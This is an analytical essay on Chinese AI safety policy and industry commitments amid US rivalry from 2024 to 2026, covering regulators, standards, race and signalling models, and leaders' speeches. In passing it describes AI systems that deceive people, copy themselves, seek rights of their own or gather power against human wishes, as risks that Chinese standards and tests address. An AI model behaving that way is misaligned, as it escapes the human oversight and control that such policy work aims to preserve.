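# China's AI Safety Policy and Industry Commitments under Rivalry with the United States, 2024–2026

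## Who makes AI policy in China and what safety means there

China and the United States are the two main developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the lead in it as a matter of national power. Since 2024, China has also published a national framework that classifies AI risks, set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and proposed a world organisation on AI cooperation, and its largest AI companies have made safety pledges. How much weight these steps deserve depends on who is behind them, whether they are binding, and which meaning of *anquan* (安全) is intended, since the Chinese word covers both "safety" and "security".

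### From the Party leadership to the companies

The Chinese Communist Party holds political power over AI, while state bodies write most of the policy documents. Matt Sheehan describes this arrangement in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that outsiders can see little of the internal politics and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The Party controls the ministries through top-level commissions and Party committees inside each organisation. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the large development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy. The ministries and agencies one level below it issue nearly all regulations.

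The most important of these for an AI company is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It started as a regulator of online content, then wrote and enforced the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and labels for AI-generated material. It is close to the leadership because it is also the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now.

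The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, came to AI policy later. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the science ministry led AI policy from 2017, the CAC took over during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020, and the NDRC gained ground after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed how far China had fallen behind. The NDRC signed the July 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and signature order is one measure of rank in the Chinese system. According to Sheehan, the leadership also gave the NDRC the unannounced task of coordinating AI policy across ministries, but he could not establish how the coordination works.

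This looks like an early effect of rivalry on how China's government is organized, but the American lead was not the only pressure. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Those problems alone would have been reason enough to give an economic planner more say.

Other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and, since a reorganisation in 2023, has housed the office of the Party's science and technology commission, so it now advises the leadership more than it regulates. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, and became directly involved in AI policy in October 2026, when it and the science ministry proposed restricting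 exports of advanced AI technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy through its arms control department.

The bodies named on most safety documents rank below the ministries. One of them, TC260, is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It formally belongs to the national standards administration and works under the CAC's guidance. The leadership of its AI safety working group overlaps closely with other parts of the system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as chair, with vice-chairs from the national cyber emergency response centre, the industry ministry's think tank, a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security. Concordia AI is itself a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance.

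The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, tests AI models and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which it works with companies. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that the state has in some cases used the alliance to choose which companies receive subsidies. Companies may therefore sign AIIA documents for reasons that have little to do with their content.

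State-backed laboratories build models and study their risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of institutions comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes, singles out the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its evaluations and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen supplies computing power and has close ties to the military. Several of these institutions also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which has represented China among foreign safety institutes since February 2025.

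Private companies develop most of the leading models, and they also try to influence policy. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generative AI developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. Scholars objected in public, companies including the search firm Baidu lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final text.

### What binds and what does not

Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in formal authority, but English coverage often calls all of them "rules". The list below ranks them from highest to lowest.

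| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Directs all state bodies; creates no detailed duties for companies | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended 2025) |
| Departmental rule | CAC, usually with ministries | Binding on the services it covers | Interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 |
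| National standard | National standards body, through committees such as TC260 | Voluntary unless the state makes it mandatory | Security requirements for generative AI |
| Guidance document | TC260 and similar bodies | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, through AIIA | None of its own | Safety Commitments, December 2024 |

The Party holds a Third Plenum about once every five years to set its domestic programme. The July 2024 plenum called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from the same year, called this one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders care about AI safety. The call obliges officials to act but does not specify what they must do.

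China has little legislation on AI. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft AI Law, but the 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). Scholars have written model laws, which have no legal effect. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article is in the chapter on state support and promotion and commits the government to backing AI research and improving ethics guidelines and risk monitoring, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that most regulation comes through departmental rules, with the CAC and other authorities addressing one technology at a time.

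A document's formal rank does not always show how much it matters in practice. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on how to assess generative AI services. The document is not legally binding, but in practice it is part of filing, the procedure in which the CAC examines a chatbot before a company can offer it to the public. For filing, the company must test its model against a bank of questions on the risks that the document names.

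In the same document, TC260 advised companies to pay attention to AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological and chemical weapons, although it set no concrete tests for these risks. The committee dropped the long-term risks when it turned the document into a draft national standard in May 2024. They returned that September in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also not binding, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. In 2024, the most explicit official language on extreme risk was therefore in low-ranking documents. This may be changing, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

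### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators choose differently. In the title of TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI, the Carnegie Endowment translates *anquan jiben yaoqiu* as "Basic Security Requirements", while CSET translates it as "Basic Safety Requirements". On the cover of TC260's bilingual *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the word appears as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Some translators write "safety/security" throughout.

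The authorised English translation of the Third Plenum decision says "safety" where the translations of some earlier documents said "security". The difference is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the Chinese word stayed the same. At most, it shows how officials wanted foreigners to read the passage.

In Chinese AI policy, *anquan* can refer to at least three different things.

China's AI regulation focused first on content and social stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control was a central goal of the country's first three major AI regulations. The CAC calls this field "content security". A model is secure in this sense if it does not produce politically forbidden text, described in the tests as content that violates "core socialist values".

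Cybersecurity covers attacks on computer systems, data leaks and, increasingly, attacks that AI helps to carry out. It also covers threats from foreign models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

Frontier risks are the concern closest to what "AI safety" usually means in English-language research. One is that AI could help with weapons of mass destruction. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and might even gather resources or power against human wishes. Chinese institutions discuss these risks but have not put them first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a CAICT report that gives loss of control "medium-low priority" because it would be extremely severe but is unlikely soon. The report also notes that Chinese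 tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests give more attention to frontier risks.

A single Chinese "safety" test may cover all of this. CAICT's evaluation platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks for signs that a model appeals for rights of its own, which might indicate some interest in loss of control. The number of safety evaluations therefore reveals little about attention to frontier risk without a look at the questions they contain.

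Official language also regularly pairs *anquan* with development. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the balance between the two as one of Xi's core messages. The third edition of TC260's framework gives them equal weight and, in the same sentence, makes promoting innovation the first task. This is consistent to Chinese officials, who see falling behind in technology as a security problem in itself. A common phrase in Party circles is that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

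### Frontier models and the companies that make them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best-known Chinese developers near that frontier are DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025; Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, which makes GLM. Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax and Xiaomi also build large models.

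Most of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) stresses that these models are not fully open, since their training data and training code stay private. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. Open weights help safety by letting outsiders inspect a model, but they also create risks, because the developer cannot recall the model and users can remove its safeguards. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that roughly 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, now build on Chinese originals.

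How close these companies are to the frontier depends on the measure. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* (2026) cites a Stanford index that describes the performance gap with the United States as "effectively closed", and a Washington think tank that puts Chinese models months behind. The gap in computing power is larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, as of October 2026, the Chinese models trained with the most computing power had used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶, the threshold American regulators once used to identify the most powerful systems. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, partly because of American policy.

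### American moves since 2022

The main US steps, by government and by companies, are these:

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: the department extends the controls to weaker chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with them.
- July 2024: OpenAI starts to block software developers in China from connecting to its models.
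- January 2025: the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights; the Trump administration rescinds it in May.
- April 2025: Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and relents in July.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- September 2025: Anthropic bars companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.
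- December 2025: President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
- By September 2026: US officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

The first controls did less damage than Beijing feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones within the limits. But nobody knew that in late 2022, so officials made policy based on their fears. Chinese officials still describe such measures as an attempt to hold their country back. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) quotes an article in which Chen Yixin accused "certain nations" of using national security as a pretext to keep advanced technology from others.

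China had begun to control AI at home before its rivalry with the United States over AI sharpened, so not all of its AI policy can be a response to that rivalry. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, seven months before the first US chip controls, and grew out of the Party's worry about who decides what Chinese citizens read. Did the rivalry then push China to lead visibly on AI safety, to put competitiveness ahead of safety, or both? How much of this would have happened without it?

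## What rivalry could do to safety policy, in theory

Rivalry could make a government neglect AI safety, but it could also give that government new reasons to pursue it. Most formal work examines the first possibility, and much of it builds on a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which a race with a single winner can push every competitor into taking risks.

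### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

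A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and loss balance at s = μ / (e × n). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

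With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, safety settles at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the probability of disaster rises to 0.8. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions, and the probability of disaster falls to zero.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut safety most, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes more risk when the second team is close. For the two hostile teams above, either kind of knowledge raises the probability of disaster from one half to two thirds.

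### What the models imply for China

China has mostly been the follower, and the model's prediction for it depends on what each side knows. If Chinese developers know they are weak but don't know how strong their rivals are, the model predicts that they will cut safety more than the Americans do. If the gap is public, it predicts that China's own precautions will hardly matter, and that China's main effect will be to make the American leader less careful as China catches up.

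Several of the model's assumptions fit badly:

- The race has one winner and one prize. Actual AI companies release a new model every few months and share the market. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the race to artificial general intelligence, also argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize.
- Only the winner's safety counts. A Chinese open-weight model can do harm from second place.
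- Every team feels the same enmity, and the team with the best score wins for certain.
- Each team chooses once. As *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, a static race leaves no room for competitors to watch each other and coordinate over time.
- A team is a single actor. China is a state with many competing companies.

Some later models relax these assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. Unless small leads are decisive, public knowledge of capabilities then becomes safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The race in this model also gets more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows, which makes open weights a concern.

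*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models how the follower in a race behaves. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile follower that is fairly close cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance to win. If that follower catches up, the danger falls, whereas in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a closer rival always raises it. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a smaller gap between China and the United States makes the race safer.

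*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) may bear on whether China would slow down if the United States did. It models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leader gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a shared risk of disaster. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may pause on its own. Even then, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

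They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Publishing tests and disclosing internal models would therefore make restraint easier, even if neither directly made any model safer.

Little direct evidence exists on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Neither of the preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and about personal attitudes to risk, was supported. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the round before. Being behind, the effect named in the title, was a weaker predictor, statistically significant in one full specification (p = 0.048)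 but not in the other (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about races in which a disaster would hit both sides.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts an industry's resources toward speed. Competition among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu might therefore lead them to skimp on safety even if there were no American companies to catch up with.

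### How rivalry could raise safety

A rival's progress can make the danger of advanced AI more credible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that either race or pause on the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Loss of control would hurt both states whoever caused it, so a state that considers the harm great enough will pause out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of harm, the outcome may depend on trust, or the state that is ahead may pause while the other races. Each state's choice depends on how much harm its leaders expect, so a frightening American AI system could change minds in Beijing even without an accident in China.

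The fear may also be specifically of a rival's AI, as in the state security minister's warning about American models. Such a fear can be sincere and still lead to faster development, because building a strong domestic model is one defence against a strong foreign one. It could equally lead to better cyber defences or to talks.

Competition for standing among third countries could affect safety policy through reputation. Governments that build no frontier models must choose whose models to use, whose standards to adopt and which international bodies to join. If they worry about AI, a great power gains by looking responsible, and gains more when its rival looks reckless or uninterested. This incentive favours measures that foreigners can see, such as summit declarations. A confidential test of a model's ability to help build a weapon may be useful, but it does not improve a country's reputation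 abroad.

A follower might also accept limits if the leader offers something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. American export controls instead restrict China's access to technology, so they may have made such a bargain less attractive to China.

### Four readings and what would count against them

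Four explanations can account for China's safety moves. In the first, risk concern, China's leaders believe advanced AI could do grave harm and act to reduce the danger. In the second, international leadership, they want influence over global rules and the loyalty of other countries. In the third, domestic control, they use safety policy to govern information and companies at home. In the fourth, competitiveness first, they accept safety measures only as long as these do not slow growth or the effort to catch up.

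| Reading | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk concern | Tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks that can stop a release; money and staff for safety research; costly precautions that nobody abroad hears about | Years of warnings without tests, staff or consequences |
| International leadership | Launches at summits and in English; offers of membership and aid to poorer countries; more activity when Washington steps back | Most of the effort going into domestic work that China does not advertise |
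| Domestic control | Tests dominated by political content; enforcement against speech; stricter rules for public services than for internal models | Strict duties on models that never reach the public |
| Competitiveness first | Voluntary measures where risks are extreme but distant; looser rules when growth weakens; exemptions for research | The state holding back a leading Chinese model on safety grounds and accepting the loss |

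All four explanations can be true at once. The CAC can screen chatbots for forbidden text while the Shanghai AI Laboratory studies loss of control and the foreign ministry presents both abroad as responsible governance. One measure can also serve several ends. For example, a filing procedure designed for political content also gives the state a way to stop a dangerous model. The explanations can be told apart only by precautions that are expensive, invisible to foreigners and useless for political control, because only concern about risk predicts them.

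### Cheap talk and costly signals

Much of the evidence about Chinese motives consists of statements. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, but such a message can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer who must assign a worker to a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If she is happier in the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing.

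*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the situation between these extremes, where the speaker wants to exaggerate somewhat. In equilibrium, the speaker can convey a range but not an exact value, and the range gets wider as interests diverge. China and the United States are probably in this position, since neither wants a catastrophe and each wants to lead. A Chinese statement about AI risk may therefore carry some information, but China has a reason to make it whether or not the concern is real, because it pleases foreign governments. The same words can mean more inside China in a Party decision, because the decision directs officials and so has consequences of its own.

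Costly signals are a way around the problem. In an example that Farrell and Rabin credit to Michael Spence, an able worker gets more education than a less able one would find worthwhile, and employers infer that the worker is able. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to states and distinguished two kinds of cost. Leaders can sink costs, as when they pay to mobilise troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that domestic political audiences would punish them for breaking.

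For AI, a developer sinks costs when it spends scarce computing power on safety tests, and a government ties its hands when it announces a firm limit. The second kind of signal is harder to judge in China, because outsiders can rarely tell who inside the Party would punish a broken promise. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both kinds of signal worked, but that the members' foreign policy views affected how credible they found the signals. American hawks and doves may well draw different conclusions from the same Chinese step.

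A precaution is evidence that a government is concerned about AI safety if a government without that concern would be much less likely to take it. Expense alone is weak evidence. Setting up a world organisation on AI takes money and diplomatic effort, for example, but a government that only wanted influence would do it too.

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not data on China, shows how much this matters. It starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the leadership's concern about extreme AI risk is real. The updated odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the concern is real, divided by its probability if the concern is not real.

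| Evidence | Probability if concern is real | Probability if it is not | New odds | Chance that concern is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech on AI risk | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A release delayed for safety | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| No such delay | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

The speech barely changes the odds. It would take more than thirty such speeches to provide as much evidence as one delayed release, even if they were independent, which speeches from one government rarely are. The last row also matters for China, because if delays are uncommon even among those who are sincerely concerned, their absence is only mild evidence against concern.

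The result depends heavily on the second probability. A company might delay a model because it lacks chips but cite safety as the reason. If that made the probability of an apparent safety delay 0.25 even when the company had no real safety concern, the odds would rise only to 1.2.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a sincere and burdensome safety measure may not be a result of rivalry. If rivalry caused it, China would have done less, or acted later or differently, without the contest with the United States. Nobody can observe what China would have done in that case, and the nearest substitute is what it was doing before the rivalry intensified. The CAC's algorithm rules, for example, predate both the chip controls and the generative AI race, so a later rule that extends the same methods to chatbots may continue an old policy.

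A before-and-after comparison has a serious weakness here because the first chip controls and ChatGPT came within two months of each other. Any later change could be a response to American pressure, to the weak economy or to a new technology that would have worried regulators anyway. It helps to check whether the timing and content of a Chinese step suggest a response to a particular American move, and whether governments that faced the same models without competing for the lead took similar steps. If those governments did, the technology is the more likely cause, although governments also copy one another.

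Rivalry may also have prevented some safety measures, but measures that were never adopted leave fewer traces. Earlier plans offer some evidence, such as those that listed the draft AI Law before the State Council dropped it in 2025. A decision to put competitiveness first would explain the change, but so would a slow economy or a disagreement between ministries that had nothing to do with the United States.

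## What China's leaders have said about AI risk since 2024

The most authoritative Chinese statement on AI risk since 2024 is one clause in a roughly 50-page decision on economic and political reform. The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (2024) adopted the decision at the Third Plenum on 18 July 2024. The clause on "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" is one of about 300 reform measures that the Party wants completed by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Individual leaders have since spoken about AI risk at greater length, but mostly in settings that place fewer obligations on officials.

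### The Third Plenum decision

The clause comes under national and public security. Concordia AI notes that the Party grouped AI there with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The decision's industrial measures have a different emphasis. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), they include an "independent and controllable" supply chain, support for integrated circuit production, and "revolutionary breakthroughs in technology".

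Party study material for officials also combines warnings about safety with talk of rivalry with the United States. According to Concordia AI's summary, one guide warned that development must not compromise safety and urged officials to act before harm occurs. CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance* translates parts of a handbook by publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments. The handbook's answer on supply chains accuses the United States of "containment and suppression" and describes China's broad industrial base as "strategic support for victory in the contest among major powers".

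How far a leader's statement on AI risk commits ministries depends on its form and wording. The measures in the plenum's decision have a deadline, so officials must have something to report as completed for each one. The decision requires more when it tells officials to set up a supervision system for AI safety than when it tells them to improve the existing system for developing and managing generative AI. At a Politburo study session, the Party's top 24 officials hear from an expert and then from Xi. These sessions signal priorities and give ministries wording to repeat, but usually set no deadlines. Speeches to foreigners give ministries the least to act on.

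China Media Project (2024) judged that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but officials still had to decide what the supervision system should look like. On 12 August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, explained to the state news agency Xinhua what the decision meant for his agency. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, his points on AI covered Chinese-made large models and computing power first, then applications, and safety last. On safety, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and gave leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations as examples of misuse.

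More ambitious work followed the plenum, but it is less closely linked to the plenum than the timing suggests. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, but presented it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 proposal on global AI governance. In January 2025 the committee released a draft map of 24 current and future standards, with plans to cover loss of control. The industry ministry had set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the ministry's timetable of two to three years as a promising sign. Shanghai had opened an AI safety laboratory on 8 July 2024, ten days before the Central Committee adopted its decision, so some of this activity was already under way.

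### Davos and the emergency plan

On 21 January 2025 Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is executive vice premier, heads the Party's science and technology commission and sits on the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee. He called disorderly international competition in AI a "gray rhino", the Chinese policy term for a probable but neglected danger, and promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". He also compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot "step on the accelerator with confidence".

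Concordia AI takes the "gray rhino" warning seriously because top officials rarely apply the term to a specific risk, and its earlier use in finance tended to go together with government action. That precedent is weaker for AI, because Beijing can regulate its own banks but cannot end an international race alone. The warning also suited China's interests. Washington had issued its worldwide licensing rule for chips that same month, and a country that is behind loses little by asking everyone to compete less fiercely. The brakes metaphor better shows how officials reconcile safety and development, since it presents safety as a way to let China go faster.

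Two domestic steps in February 2025 were less relevant to foreign audiences. On 25 February the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China", Xi placed AI under public security, with food and drug safety, and the leadership called for "preemptive prevention".

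This is the kind of quiet, domestic measure one would expect from leaders worried about the risk. But adding an item to a list takes almost no effort, and neither text came with detailed measures for frontier AI. The other items listed with AI in both texts also suggest that officials had ordinary accidents and disorder in mind at least as much as a catastrophe.

A few days later, at the legislature's annual session, the premier's Government Work Report added large models and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) to the country's priorities but did not address AI safety. The NDRC's report explicitly mentioned "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and use for the first time. By then, AI safety was well established in documents about security but marginal in those about growth.

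### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since October 2018. Xinhua's summary, which CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates in full, gives six paragraphs to Xi's speech. The first four cover AI's strategic importance, chips and software, industry and data, and money and talent. Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and said that to "win superiority in the field of AI", China had to master high-end chips and basic software and build an "autonomously controllable" system.

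In the fifth paragraph, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with its opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". The last paragraph is about international cooperation.

Xi used "controllable" here in two senses. A system is "autonomously controllable" if foreigners cannot cut off the supply of its parts, while in the safety paragraph the word refers to how the AI behaves. An official who reads that AI must be "controllable" can therefore comply either by replacing an American chip or by testing a model.

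Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* predicted that the session would lead to tighter regulation. Over the following six months, the State Council launched the "AI+" initiative, TC260 revised its framework, and the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Officials acted on both halves of the speech, but the large national programme, "AI+", addressed the half on development.

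The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps a similar separation. According to Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the Party's recommendations for the plan discuss AI in a passage on "Digital China" and call for breakthroughs in "basic theories and core technologies" and a stronger supply of computing power. The finished plan covers security much later, in a part of its own. The bilingual *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* shows that this part has separate chapters on national security capacity and on "public safety governance", the field to which the Politburo had assigned AI in February 2025.

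### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had spoken there in person. Safety was the second of his four points, after innovation and before culture and global governance. He said governments should build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he returned to the subject and asked them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text).

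In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the second phrase Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points to the position of the safety passage, since leaders used to leave the subject to the end or mention it only briefly.

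Xi promoted AI development just as strongly as in 2025. He called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", encouraged open source and wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". But he did not mention self-reliance, chips or superiority, which had dominated the April 2025 speech to the Politburo. He was addressing governments that China wants as partners, and he spoke instead about openness and sharing and complained about "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism clearly aimed at Washington.

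The Chinese and English texts of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) differ in two relevant places. In Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which sounds more cautious. But the English is weaker on loss of control. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their precautions, and the English loses most of that link. The translators were probably not trying to make Xi look more safety-minded abroad, since they weakened his strongest sentence on the subject.

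*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the words on human control but omits those on loss of control. It also omits most of the closing passage, so the ministry probably cut the words only for length. Still, the omission suggests that the ministry did not consider the phrase the main news.

It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry, as many Western safety researchers do, about AI having goals of its own. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks may indicate some concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

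Lu's explanation directly involves rivalry. In her account, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As the models approached the frontier, China faced the risks itself, and it had to engage with other countries' worries to lead credibly abroad. Either reason would predict the same speech, so the speech is not evidence of which mattered more.

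### Mythos and the state security minister

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and kept access to it restricted. The New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model* (2026).

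Chinese institutions were seriously discussing Mythos by June. Li Yan, of a think tank close to the security authorities, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) that such breakthroughs, and the power they give a few technology giants, could intensify geopolitical competition. On 16 June, a Tsinghua University centre and a finance forum brought together nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms to discuss the model's threat to the financial system (Trivium China, *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance*, 2026).

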